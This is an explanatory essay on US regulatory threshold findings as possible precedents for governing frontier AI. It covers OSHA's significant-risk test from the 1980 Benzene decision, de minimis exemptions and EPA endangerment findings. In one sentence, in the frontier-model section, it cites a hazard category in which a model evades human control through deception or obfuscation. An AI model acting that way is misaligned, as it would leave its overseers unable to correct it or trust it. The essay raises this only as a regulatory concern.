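# Significant-risk and de minimis findings in US regulatory law as precedents for AI

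## What is a threshold finding, and why does it matter for frontier AI?

A threshold finding is a determination about a hazard that a statute requires an agency to make before it may, or must, regulate that hazard. Such findings have shaped US health and environmental law since the 1970s. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has to find that a substance poses a "significant" risk to workers before it sets a permanent limit on exposure. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to find that a pollutant endangers public health or welfare before it limits that pollutant in car exhaust. Agencies also disregard some risks as too small to deserve attention, and lawyers call these risks de minimis.

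Governments now face a similar decision about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some people who study these models fear that they could carry out damaging cyberattacks, act outside human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Others think such outcomes are unlikely. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm, and that experts disagree about how probable this is. Regulators of chemicals and air pollution have dealt with similar disagreement for decades, so their tests are a reasonable place to start.

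### Statutes, rules and courts

Congress rarely writes exposure limits or emission standards itself. It passes a statute that sets a goal and authorizes an agency to write the detailed rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021), Congress delegates mainly because agencies have technical expertise it lacks, and the main worry is that the officials who write the rules do not answer directly to voters. A valid rule binds the public and the courts just as a statute does.

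An agency has only the power Congress grants it. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers it. If no statute covers a new hazard, an agency may be able to warn people about it, but it cannot forbid anything.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default steps for making a rule. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and names the legal authority it relies on. It accepts comments from anyone, typically for at least 30 days, and has to answer the significant ones. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. An agency has to follow the same steps to amend or repeal a rule,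 so a later administration can undo a regulation but has to go through the process again.

A person or company injured by the rule can then sue. The court usually considers first whether Congress gave the agency the power it used. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to the agency's reading of an ambiguous statute when they decide this. Under the major questions doctrine, they also require clear authorization from Congress on matters of great economic and political significance. An agency that tried to stretch an old statute to cover frontier AI would face both obstacles.

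The court also reviews the agency's reasoning. Under the "arbitrary and capricious" test, the agency must have examined the relevant data and rationally connected the facts to its choice. Judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's or uphold a rule for a reason the agency never gave. They sometimes defer more than usual to an agency's predictions on scientific questions. Some statutes, including the one that governs OSHA, require "substantial evidence", meaning the record must contain enough support for the agency's factual findings.

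A court can also order an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. Environmental groups or unions can therefore sue an agency for failing to make a threshold finding, just as companies can sue it for making one on weak evidence.

### Hazard, risk and what to count

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm under actual conditions. Benzene, an industrial chemical also present in motor fuel, illustrates the difference. In its 1980 decision on OSHA's benzene limit, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that benzene vapor can kill within minutes at 20,000 parts per million and can cause vertigo and nausea at 250 to 500 parts per million. It also noted that everyone in the country breathes some benzene, at concentrations from a few parts per billion to half a part per million. The risk from the same hazard therefore differs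 enormously with exposure. Toxicologists use a dose-response curve to describe how the probability of harm changes with the amount of exposure, and most disputes concern the low end of the curve, where data are scarce.

Individual risk is the chance that one exposed person is harmed over a stated period. Population risk is the expected number of people harmed in the whole exposed group. One hazard can pose a higher individual risk than another but a lower population risk. In the benzene proceedings, industry witnesses testified that exposure at the levels of the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. At that rate, 15 workers would die over a 45-year working life, or 1 in 2,000. Suppose a contaminant in food gives each of 340 million people a lifetime risk of one in a million. Each person's risk is 500 times smaller than the worker's, but the expected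 number of deaths is 340, more than twenty times as many. An official who cares most about the person at greatest risk would start with the factory, while one who wants to prevent the most deaths would start with the food.

Severity complicates the comparison further. Over 45 years, fifteen expected deaths among workers could occur one at a time, or they could represent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single explosion that kills 15,000 people. Probability multiplied by severity gives 15 in both cases. But in the explosion case, almost certainly nobody will die during the 45 years, so an inspector could learn very little from a long record without accidents about whether the estimate was right. Much of the worry about frontier AI concerns harms of this sort.

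### Three kinds of gate

Threshold findings and exemptions act as gates between a hazard and a rule. They differ most in what happens when the evidence is missing.

Under the first kind of threshold finding, an agency must show that a risk is significant before it regulates. The 1980 benzene decision set this rule for OSHA's permanent standards. Three of the justices in that case wrote that OSHA must show, on substantial evidence, that a significant risk is more likely than not, but does not need scientific certainty. If the record cannot support that finding, OSHA may not tighten the exposure limit, and workers bear the consequences if the risk turns out to be real.

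Congress can instead require the party opposing a rule to prove that the substance is safe, as the same opinion notes some statutes on toxic substances do. Under such a statute, a lack of evidence favors the restriction. The burden of proof can therefore decide a case before anyone has looked at the science, which is a good reason to settle it openly when drafting a statute about a poorly understood technology.

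The second kind of threshold finding, a de minimis finding, is used when a statute already covers a broad class of risks and the agency seeks to exempt the trivial ones. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* compares this to a police officer who lets a driver go for exceeding the speed limit by one mile per hour. Interest in such exemptions grew as chemists learned to detect hazardous substances in parts per trillion and researchers found natural carcinogens widespread in ordinary food. An agency required to regulate every carcinogen it could detect would never finish. Industry also had reason to favor exemptions, because with a fixed floor, companies would know how low a risk must be to escape regulation.

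Because the mandate already applies, whoever wants the exemption, usually the agency itself, has to justify it. A risk that nobody has measured can't be shown to be trivial, so the ordinary duty to regulate remains. A court can set aside an exemption it finds unsupported. The National Academies chapter also raises an objection in principle, which is that a formal exemption can look like official approval of risks that agencies had previously tolerated only for practical reasons. People may care more about the character of a risk than its size, particularly when the risk is uncertain and involves cancer.

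The third kind is the endangerment finding, which concerns harm that has not yet occurred. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must set standards for vehicle emissions once it finds that they contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The agency must make the finding and defend it in court, so the burden again falls on government, but anticipated danger is easier to prove than actual injury. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in gasoline, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., read the similar words "will endanger" as allowing EPA to weigh risks and act before harm happens. Gaps in the evidence therefore do not automatically block a rule, but without a reasoned basis for anticipating harm, EPA cannot make the finding and has no duty to set standards.

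Many rules can depend on a single finding and last only as long as it does, as EPA's finding on greenhouse gases shows. In 2007 the Supreme Court directed EPA to decide, on the science, whether these gases endanger the public. As the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) recounts, EPA concluded in 2009 that they do, and its first greenhouse gas standards for vehicles followed in 2010. According to PBS News' *Groups sue Trump's EPA over repeal of rule that supported climate protections*, the finding came to support nearly all climate regulation under the Clean Air Act. On February 12, 2026, EPA repealed it, along with every federal greenhouse gas standard for motor vehicles. S&P Global reported EPA's stated reason, that the Act gave it no authority to set those standards. As of June, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal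 of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), there had been two waves of lawsuits, and the courts were still scheduling briefs.

### Frontier models and the hazards at issue

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier models on very large amounts of data and computing power, and these models can write software, analyze scientific problems and do many other tasks. Several legal definitions identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and often set the threshold at 10^26. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that this measure is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider can check it. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and more efficient methods can produce a highly capable model with less compute than the law specifies. A compute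 threshold determines which models a law covers without requiring anyone to find that any of them is dangerous.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and since rescinded, listed three hazards that are still central to much of the debate. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might automatically find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

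In chemical regulation, these would be called descriptions of hazards. The order made this fairly clear, since a model met its definition even if the developer had added safeguards to block its dangerous abilities. An estimate of risk would have to account for those safeguards, how easily users get around them, what else an attacker needs, and how quickly defenders respond. Making a biological weapon, for example, takes materials, laboratory skill and intent in addition to any expert answers a model provides. It is therefore possible to be confident that a model is hazardous and still be very unsure how much risk it poses.

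### Disclosure duties and binding restrictions

Crossing the compute threshold in the 2023 order triggered a duty to report to the government but did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. AI laws can impose two kinds of burden, disclosure duties and binding restrictions. A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report something, such as its safety procedures, test results or a serious incident. A binding restriction legally limits developing, releasing or using a model, for instance by banning release until the model passes a specified test. The government can enforce both, but a company that has only a disclosure duty may report that its model is dangerous and then release it anyway.

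If officials do not know how large a risk is, they have a reason to collect information, and that can be enough to justify disclosure. Workplace law has followed this logic. According to the 1980 benzene opinion, OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below the legal limit, partly to learn whether the limit was too high. A Justice Department brief on cottonseed dust describes how medical experts who lacked good evidence on the risk in American mills unanimously recommended medical surveillance, partly to build that evidence. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar argument about AI, proposing more transparency, outside evaluation and systems for reporting harm after release. They also argue that evidence should include modeling, simulation and adversarial tests, in which evaluators try to make a model misbehave, as well as harms already observed.

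Restrictions need a stronger justification, because a mistaken restriction can delay useful work in medicine or science and impose large costs for little safety. But information from reporting may come too late to prevent harm. With benzene, a surveillance program could detect early damage in some workers and protect the rest. Reporting would not offer the same protection if the first clear evidence of an AI hazard were a catastrophe. How far the older tests can guide AI policy depends a good deal on whether AI hazards give warning early enough to act on.

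Congress and state legislatures could also restrict frontier models directly, without asking any agency for a finding. The precedents would not bind them as a statute binds OSHA or EPA, but legislators would still have to decide which errors to risk and who should bear the burden of proof. They would also have to decide how much government must know about an AI hazard before it has good reason to impose a binding restriction, which is the question threshold findings exist to settle.

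## What did the Supreme Court require in the Benzene case?

In July 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on benzene in workplace air because the agency had not found that the old limit left workers facing a significant risk. Five of the nine justices supported that result, but they disagreed about the reasons. Justice Stevens set out the significant-risk requirement in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Chief Justice Burger and Justice Stewart joined his whole opinion and Justice Powell joined most of it, making it a plurality opinion, one vote short of a majority.

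### How OSHA arrived at 1 part per million

Since 1971, OSHA had limited benzene exposure to 10 parts per million (ppm), averaged over an eight-hour day, a figure it took from a voluntary national standard. During the 1970s, evidence accumulated that benzene causes leukemia. Most of it came from people exposed to high levels, such as Turkish shoemakers working in badly ventilated rooms at 150 to 650 ppm. By 1976 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), OSHA's research arm, regarded the link as proven. NIOSH still had no dose-response data, but it urged OSHA to set the limit as low as possible and soon settled on 1 ppm. It had first used that number for another carcinogen, vinyl chloride, because simple instruments could not detect much less.

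Investigators studying two Ohio factories found seven deaths from leukemia among 748 workers, where they would have expected 1.4. NIOSH mistakenly told OSHA that the workers' benzene exposures had generally been between zero and 15 ppm. The investigators had relied on a 1946 state report that described conditions at one plant as "safe", at a time when officials considered 100 ppm safe. A 1948 survey of the other plant found levels well over 100 ppm. OSHA eventually conceded that it could not tie the deaths to any particular exposure level.

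This left one study, by Dow Chemical, with evidence of extra leukemia at benzene levels below 10 ppm. Three of 594 workers had died of leukemia, when 0.2 deaths were expected. The researchers warned against treating this as proof, because all three had probably handled other suspect chemicals, and nobody had died of leukemia in a group with much higher benzene exposure.

OSHA's policy for any carcinogen was to assume that no safe level existed unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and then to set the lowest feasible limit. By "feasible" it meant achievable with available technology and without threatening the survival of the industry. Some scientists supported the assumption with the "one hit" theory, which holds that a single molecule of a carcinogen can alter a cell's DNA and eventually produce a tumor. Industry witnesses replied that the body can break down the molecule, repair the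 DNA or destroy the altered cell. Because the policy made the evidence at 10 ppm irrelevant, OSHA did not think it needed better evidence. When it proposed the new limit in 1977, it asked the public only whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

OSHA estimated that employers would have to invest about $266 million in equipment and spend $187 million to $205 million on operating costs in the first year, then about $34 million a year. It estimated that about 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene as a result. Justice Stevens noted that refineries producing benzene would pay about $82,000 for each worker they protected, while rubber manufacturers would pay $1,390. Justice Marshall, dissenting, called the per-worker figures misleading because most of the spending would be one-time and would also protect workers hired later.

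The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down OSHA's final benzene rule in 1978. It held that OSHA had to quantify the rule's benefits and show that they bore a reasonable relation to its costs. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a 1981 law review comment, lists three other appeals courts that had upheld OSHA limits in similar disputes over asbestos, vinyl chloride and coke-oven fumes, so the Supreme Court had a conflict among the appeals courts to resolve.

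### Two sections of one statute

The case depended on two provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (the OSH Act). Section 3(8) defines a standard as a requirement "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Section 6(b)(5), which covers toxic materials, is much more demanding and requires OSHA to choose the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health", even after a working life of regular exposure.

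The government argued that section 3(8) was a definition with almost no legal effect of its own. On that view, section 6(b)(5) required OSHA to remove any risk of serious harm, however small, as far as industry could afford. Industry argued that the two sections together required costs to be roughly proportionate to benefits.

Stevens accepted neither reading in full. He held that section 3(8) applies to every permanent standard, including those for toxic materials. Because a standard must be necessary to provide "safe" employment, the workplace must be unsafe without it. "Safe" does not mean free of risk, since people don't consider driving or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA therefore has to find that a significant risk exists and that a change in practices would reduce it. Section 6(b)(5) directs the agency to set the most protective feasible standard only after it makes that finding. Stevens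 left open whether the standard's benefits must also justify its costs, a question the Court took up the following year in the Cotton Dust case.

He drew some support from the debates in Congress. Senator Dominick had objected that an early draft, which promised that no employee would suffer "any" impairment, might oblige OSHA to deal with black flies in Minnesota. Congress changed "any" to "material". The hazards Congress discussed were also very large. A Senate committee, for example, cited statistics that 20,000 of 50,000 insulation workers were likely to die of diseases caused by asbestos.

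OSHA's conduct did not fit its theory very well. If every exposure to benzene carried some risk and the Act required the lowest feasible exposure, the agency should have pushed exposure in each industry as close to zero as was feasible there. Instead it applied a 1 ppm limit to every industry, largely for administrative convenience. It also required medical examinations only above 0.5 ppm, although its consultant had advised that examinations below that level were affordable.

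Stevens also worried about how much power the government's reading would give OSHA. NIOSH had published a list of 2,415 potential workplace carcinogens, and OSHA had tentatively classified 269 of them as proven. Under the cancer policy, OSHA could impose very large costs to reduce exposure to any of these, even if most experts thought the remaining risk was trivial. Stevens would not assume that Congress had intended this unless it had said so clearly. He added that such a "sweeping delegation of legislative power" might be unconstitutional under two 1935 decisions, which was a reason to prefer a narrower reading.

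### The burden of proof and the size of the risk

Stevens placed the burden on OSHA to show, on substantial evidence, that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not presented a significant risk of material harm to health. The party proposing a rule normally carries this burden unless Congress shifts it, as it did to pesticide makers. OSHA had in effect shifted the burden without Congress's permission by requiring industry to prove that a safe level of benzene existed. Industry could not have proved this, because even its witnesses agreed that only zero exposure would protect every worker with absolute certainty.

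"More likely than not" refers to the strength of OSHA's evidence, not to a worker's chance of falling ill. Even a small chance of death can be a significant risk, and OSHA must show that such a risk probably exists.

Stevens gave two examples to show how large a risk he had in mind. If the odds are one in a billion that someone will die of cancer from taking a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling gasoline vapor containing 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act. OSHA has since relied heavily on the one-in-a-thousand figure.

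The risks in the Court's two examples differ by a factor of a million, but the first is the risk from a single drink of water and the second is the risk from regularly breathing gasoline vapor. Someone who takes five drinks of water a day for 70 years takes about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 8,000, which is much closer to the 1 in 1,000 of the gasoline example. Anyone who borrows a number like this for a new statute has to specify the exposure and the period it covers.

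The industry's own estimate was at most about 1.1 deaths a year per 100,000 workers, or 1 in 2,000 over a working life. That is half of Stevens's one-in-a-thousand figure, so OSHA might have called even the estimate from the rule's opponents significant.

Stevens wrote that OSHA might have thought saving two lives every six years in a workforce of 30,000 was enough to justify the new limit. But OSHA had never said so. It had called the estimate unreliable and said that, because no safe level was known, it had to choose the most protective limit anyway. The justices could not supply the missing reason for OSHA, so they did not decide whether a risk of 1 in 2,000 would have been enough.

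The witness who produced the estimate said that he had worked from "a lousy set of data" and that the result was "slightly better than a guess". Marshall went through the witness's assumptions. One was that the Ohio workers breathed about 100 ppm of benzene. If they had breathed less, benzene was more dangerous per unit than the witness calculated. He had also assumed that the quarter of the workers whom investigators could not find were alive and would never develop leukemia.

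The figure may also have been low for the workers at greatest risk, because it appears to be based on workers' actual exposures, many of which were far below the legal limit. On the witness's straight-line dose-response curve, if the 30,000 workers averaged 2 ppm, a worker who spent 45 years at the 10 ppm limit would face five times the average risk, or about 1 in 400. Burger described the required finding in terms of a worker who spends a whole career at the maximum permitted level.

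### What OSHA does not have to prove

The government had warned that this burden would force OSHA to wait for people to die. Stevens disagreed, writing that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA does not have to calculate the exact probability of harm, and it decides in the first instance which risks are significant. In a footnote, he agreed with Marshall that facts can establish how large a risk is but cannot alone settle whether people should tolerate it. The agency needs substantial evidence for the size of the risk, but calling it significant is largely a policy judgment.

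OSHA does not need scientific certainty because the Act allows it to rely on the "best available evidence", and courts should give it some leeway at the frontiers of scientific knowledge. It may use conservative assumptions when interpreting data on carcinogens, even if this risks protecting workers too much, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supports those assumptions.

This last concession allows an agency with good data only at 100 ppm to assume that risk falls in proportion to exposure, and so estimate that 10 ppm carries a tenth of the risk. The one-hit theory is a common argument for that assumption. OSHA could have used the theory to help estimate the risk, but instead treated it as a reason not to ask how large the risk was.

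Stevens pointed to earlier rules to show that such findings were possible. For coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, OSHA had calculated more than 200 extra deaths a year among 21,000 workers. That annual rate of nearly 1 in 100 was more than 800 times the rate in the industry's benzene estimate. For vinyl chloride, OSHA had evidence that 100 of 200 animals died during 11 months of exposure at 50 ppm. Benzene was harder because scientists had not yet produced leukemia in laboratory animals with it. Stevens still thought the studies of workers would at least help OSHA judge whether a significant risk at 10 ppm was more likely than not.

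OSHA could require monitoring at exposures below the limit, which offered some protection if the agency's assumptions proved wrong. Medical tests could provide evidence for a lower limit and identify unusually susceptible workers, so that employers could move them before they suffered permanent damage.

How well monitoring would work depends on the disease. Changes in the blood can show up early, and some witnesses testified that these changes disappear once exposure ends. Leukemia develops much more slowly. Marshall cited evidence that it can appear anywhere from two to more than 20 years after exposure, and later when the exposure is low. Monitoring might therefore take decades to reveal that a limit was too lenient, and by then many workers would already have had harmful exposure.

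### The separate opinions

Burger joined Stevens but wrote separately to stress the limits of the courts' role. He thought that once OSHA has properly considered the facts, the agency decides whether a risk is significant, even if the resulting rule looks unwise. He also read the Act as letting OSHA decline to regulate de minimis risks, and warned that "perfect safety is a chimera". Stevens had written that OSHA must quantify a risk sufficiently to call it significant "in an understandable way", and Burger admitted that it was difficult to say precisely what this meant.

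Powell agreed that OSHA must find a significant risk, but he did not join the part of Stevens's opinion on the burden of proof. He thought Stevens had been unfair in saying that OSHA "did not even attempt" to meet its burden. OSHA had argued, as a fallback, that the evidence on benzene itself showed a hazard serious enough to justify the expense. Powell thought this argument included a finding of significant risk, so he asked whether the record supported it. He considered the question close but found OSHA's support inadequate. He would also have let OSHA rely on the weight of expert opinion if no known method could produce a reasonable numerical estimate.

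Powell's second objection was about cost. He believed a standard cannot be "reasonably necessary" if its expense is wholly disproportionate to its benefits. Industries have limited resources, so money spent on a speculative reduction in one risk may leave a worse one unaddressed. Dale (1981), in *Avoiding the Use of Cost-Benefits Analysis in the Context of Occupational Safety*, observes that no other justice endorsed this approach.

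Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the rule, but on different grounds. He thought Congress had avoided the hardest choice in the statute, which was how much industry should pay to prevent deaths that are only statistical possibilities. He called the words "to the extent feasible" a "legislative mirage" that each member of Congress could interpret as he liked. He would have struck down the first sentence of section 6(b)(5), as it applied to substances with no known or achievable safe level, because he thought it unconstitutionally transferred legislative power. No other justice joined him. The Court had not used this nondelegation doctrine to invalidate an act of Congress since 1935, although litigants still invoke it against broad regulatory statutes.

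Justice Marshall dissented, joined by Justices Brennan, White and Blackmun. He denied that OSHA had blindly applied a policy. The agency had heard 95 witnesses over 17 days and collected more than 50 volumes of evidence. It had found that benzene was dangerous below 10 ppm and that the danger fell with exposure, but that nobody could responsibly say by how much. Marshall thought the Act allowed OSHA to regulate on the basis of those findings, and that requiring more would place "the burden of medical uncertainty" on workers, the people Congress had meant to protect.

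Marshall also thought the requirement would encourage a kind of dishonesty, because an agency that must produce an estimate the data cannot support will either do nothing or present arbitrary assumptions to the public as science. Stevens answered that OSHA had rejected methods such as dose-response curves partly because it believed only absolute safety would do, so it had not simply tried and failed to measure the risk. Stevens read OSHA's reasons fairly, but he did not answer Marshall's concern about a hazard that an agency has honestly tried and failed to quantify.

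### Counting the votes

Because the justices divided in several directions, the support for each proposition varied:

| Proposition | Votes | Justices |
|---|---|---|
| The 1 ppm limit is invalid | 5 | Stevens, Stewart, Burger, Powell, Rehnquist |
| OSHA must find a significant risk before it sets a permanent standard | 4 | Stevens, Stewart, Burger, Powell |
| OSHA must show that a significant risk is more likely than not | 3 | Stevens, Stewart, Burger |
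| OSHA may regulate a risk that it cannot quantify | 5 | Powell, Marshall, Brennan, White, Blackmun |
| Costs must bear a reasonable relation to benefits | 1 | Powell |
| Part of section 6(b)(5) is an unconstitutional delegation | 1 | Rehnquist |

Only four justices supported the significant-risk requirement, and three supported the "more likely than not" formula. At least five would have let OSHA regulate without quantifying the risk, as Justice Marshall pointed out. He thought even the plurality might accept a very rough estimate. However, four of those five votes came from dissenting justices, so they showed how the Court might decide a later case but were not binding.

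Marshall also counted five votes for only limited judicial review of OSHA's judgments about significance, but he was probably too optimistic. Powell called the weighing of costs and benefits largely a policy judgment, but he expressly declined to say how closely courts should review such judgments in other cases. Stevens also left open the standard of review for significance.

Powell's position is the most relevant one for an agency facing a hazard with no usable dose-response curve, which frontier AI may well be. He accepted the significant-risk requirement but would have let an agency meet it with expert judgment, provided the agency first showed, on substantial evidence, that the available methods of estimating the risk were too imprecise to give a reasonable number.

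### Did the plurality invent the requirement?

Marshall called the threshold finding "the plurality's own invention", and he had good arguments. Congress routinely puts phrases like "reasonably necessary or appropriate" into regulatory statutes, and courts had treated them as requiring only a reasonable connection between a rule and the statute's purpose. Dale supports him, citing a case in which the Supreme Court read "necessary and proper" in the Truth in Lending Act as giving the Federal Reserve Board broad discretion. The Fifth Circuit had relied on its own reading of similar words in consumer product law, but that statute uses the phrase "unreasonable risk of injury". As the government's lawyers argued, people tolerate the danger of a knife because knives are useful, and the OSH Act contains no comparable language about toxic substances.

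Marshall also objected that Stevens had let the vague definition in section 3(8) override the specific command in section 6(b)(5). The definition was already in the bill when senators complained that the bill would require a world without risk. None of them suggested that section 3(8) solved the problem, and they changed section 6(b)(5) instead. Rehnquist agreed with Marshall about this part of the history and found it difficult to see section 3(8) as a general check on OSHA's duty. A majority of five justices therefore doubted the textual basis of the significant-risk requirement for which the case is known.

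Stevens also had some support in the text. Section 3 contains the only substantive criteria for some other kinds of OSHA standard, so Congress must have meant its definitions to have legal effect. The Act also lets OSHA issue emergency standards without the usual procedure, but only if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is "necessary". Stevens thought it would be odd for Congress to limit emergency standards so carefully and place no comparable limit on permanent ones. Marshall replied that a strict test for emergency standards does not imply any particular test for permanent ones. The emergency provision can even count against Stevens, since it shows that Congress knew how to require a threshold finding when it wanted one.

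The charge that the plurality invented the significant-risk requirement seems too strong for the basic idea but about right for the details. A law that aims at "safe" workplaces can reasonably be read to allow very small risks. But neither section contains the word "significant", and the "more likely than not" test comes from general principles of administrative procedure. Stevens's concern about giving OSHA unlimited power probably shaped the requirement as much as the wording of section 3(8) did.

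The two sides were also closer on trivial risks than their language suggests. At oral argument, the government's own lawyer suggested that a rule against a negligible threat might be open to challenge as arbitrary. They mainly disagreed about hazards like benzene at 10 ppm, where there is good reason to expect some harm but little idea how much. Under Stevens's rule, workers bear that uncertainty until the evidence improves, while under Marshall's, employers may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars for a benefit that turns out to be small. Congress could have settled the matter with clearer wording in 1970 and was still free to do so after 1980, but Marshall noted that workers would then have to seek protection from Congress that he believed they had already won.

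## How has the significant-risk test worked since 1980?

Congress did not rewrite the OSH Act after the Benzene decision. The significant-risk requirement had lacked a majority in that decision, but most of the justices endorsed it in the Cotton Dust case in 1981, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017). OSHA then had to work out what kind of finding would satisfy a court.

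### One death per thousand workers

OSHA's general policy is to treat one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as clearly significant, according to its *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), a notice asking for advice on updating its exposure limits. The figure comes from a gasoline vapor example that Justice Stevens offered only as an illustration, and OSHA acknowledges that the decision does not require any particular benchmark.

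To compare a chemical with the benchmark, OSHA staff collect the studies that relate exposure to disease and choose the data best suited to statistical analysis. They fit a dose-response curve and extend it below the exposures researchers observed. Then they test how much the estimated risk changes under different assumptions, and calculate the risk from 45 years of exposure at several possible limits. Outside scientists review the whole assessment.

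The one-in-a-thousand benchmark identifies risks that are clearly large enough to regulate, but it does not set a level below which risks are too small. In its 1987 formaldehyde rule, OSHA suggested that a risk approaching six in a million, about 170 times smaller than the benchmark, could count as significant. OSHA has also sometimes measured risk by deaths and sometimes by cases of serious illness.

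OSHA also considers more than the number. In a rule on hexavalent chromium, a group of compounds that cause lung cancer, OSHA (2006) compared the workers' risk with the risks in a wide range of other occupations, as it had done in its rules on individual substances since Benzene. It also looked at shorter exposures, estimating that five years at 10 micrograms per cubic meter of air (µg/m³), which was below the old limit, would cause 2 to 12 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers.

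### Benzene returns to 1 ppm

OSHA began work on a new benzene rule in 1983 and finished in September 1987. The new rule set the same 1 ppm limit that the Supreme Court had struck down, along with a 5 ppm limit for short periods (OSHA, *Benzene*, 1987). Both limits are still listed in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations.

By then, researchers had much better evidence on how risk varied with exposure. *Benzene and leukemia*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in April 1987, followed exposed workers and estimated each one's cumulative exposure in ppm-years, the concentration multiplied by the years of exposure. Leukemia deaths were 9% above the expected number among workers with less than 40 ppm-years, about three times the expected number at 40 to 199, and 66 times in the most heavily exposed group. A worker who spent 45 years at the old 10 ppm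 limit would accumulate 450 ppm-years, compared with 45 at the new 1 ppm limit.

OSHA's analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm, according to *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article in the industrial hygiene magazine *The Synergist*. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, a career at 10 ppm would kill about 100 workers in 1,000. The industry estimate in the 1980 case implied a risk closer to 1 in 400 for such a worker, one-fortieth as much. Because OSHA had not yet made the required finding, the Court had left in place a limit at which, on OSHA's later figures, the risk was about 100 times the benchmark.

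*Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimates that workplace benzene exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 will eventually cause 30 to 490 extra leukemia deaths. The range is wide because it draws on three studies with different estimates of benzene's potency. It may overstate the deaths due to the delay, because it counts every exposure above 1 ppm and some employers would presumably have broken the lower limit had it been in force.

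The estimate of 10 deaths per 1,000 at the *new* limit is also well above the benchmark. OSHA went no lower because of feasibility, and the same thing has happened with other substances:

| Substance and year of rule | New limit | Estimated risk at the new limit over 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene, 1987 | 1 ppm | 10 deaths per 1,000 workers (The Synergist) |
| Hexavalent chromium, 2006 | 5 µg/m³ | More than 10 lung cancers per 1,000 (OSHA) |
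| Silica, 2016 | 50 µg/m³ | 44 deaths per 1,000 from lung diseases other than cancer (D.C. Circuit) |

In practice, OSHA must find a significant risk before it can act, and feasibility then largely determines how strictly it regulates. Workers exposed at the legal limit can therefore still face risks that OSHA itself considers significant.

### When the evidence falls short

OSHA looked for a significant risk in cottonseed mills and did not find one. The mills separate raw cottonseed into fuzz, hulls and kernels, which is dusty work. Studies of American workers found reduced lung function, but no increase in byssinosis, the "brown lung" disease common in textile mills, and no dose-response relationship at current exposures. Foreign workers who breathed far more dust had more chronic lung disease.

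In 1985 OSHA concluded that there was "not sufficient evidence of significant risk" to justify a lower limit. It then removed the existing limit of 1,000 µg/m³, according to the Department of Justice's 1988 brief, *National Cottonseed Products Association v. McLaughlin*. To do that, OSHA needed evidence that a significant risk was *unlikely* without the limit. It thought it could reach that conclusion only if mills kept testing workers' lungs, the kind of safeguard Stevens had endorsed in 1980. The industry objected to paying for the tests, though they cost only about $70,000 a year across an industry with revenue of $778 million. The appeals court in Washington upheld the tests in 1987, so evidence was still collected after the limit was removed.

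OSHA's largest defeat came when it tried to regulate many substances at once. By 1988 it had issued only 24 standards for individual substances, and it expected reviewing the chemicals already in use to take decades at that rate. In 1989 it issued one rule with limits for 428 substances. The rule lowered 212 existing limits and added 164 new ones, mostly following the recommendations of a private association of industrial hygienists. OSHA generally looked for studies showing harm below the existing limit instead of calculating a risk for each chemical. It then chose a new limit using its judgment and, in many cases, a safety factor. It estimated that the whole rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

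The Eleventh Circuit struck down all 428 limits in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992). Judge Fay wrote that OSHA could combine many substances in one rule but had to justify each limit separately. The agency had to "quantify or explain, at least to some reasonable degree," the risk from each substance. For most, it had summarized a few studies and declared the risk significant. Its limit for bismuth telluride seemed to depend on one study in which animals showed almost no effects at concentrations several times higher than the limit, and it cited no studies for aluminum welding fumes.

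OSHA replied that scientists had not developed dose-response models for most substances that do not cause cancer. The judges were unconvinced, because OSHA had managed to estimate such risks for lead and cotton dust. They also faulted OSHA for not explaining how it chose the safety factor for each chemical. They wrote that the agency may make cautious assumptions but has to give a scientific basis for them.

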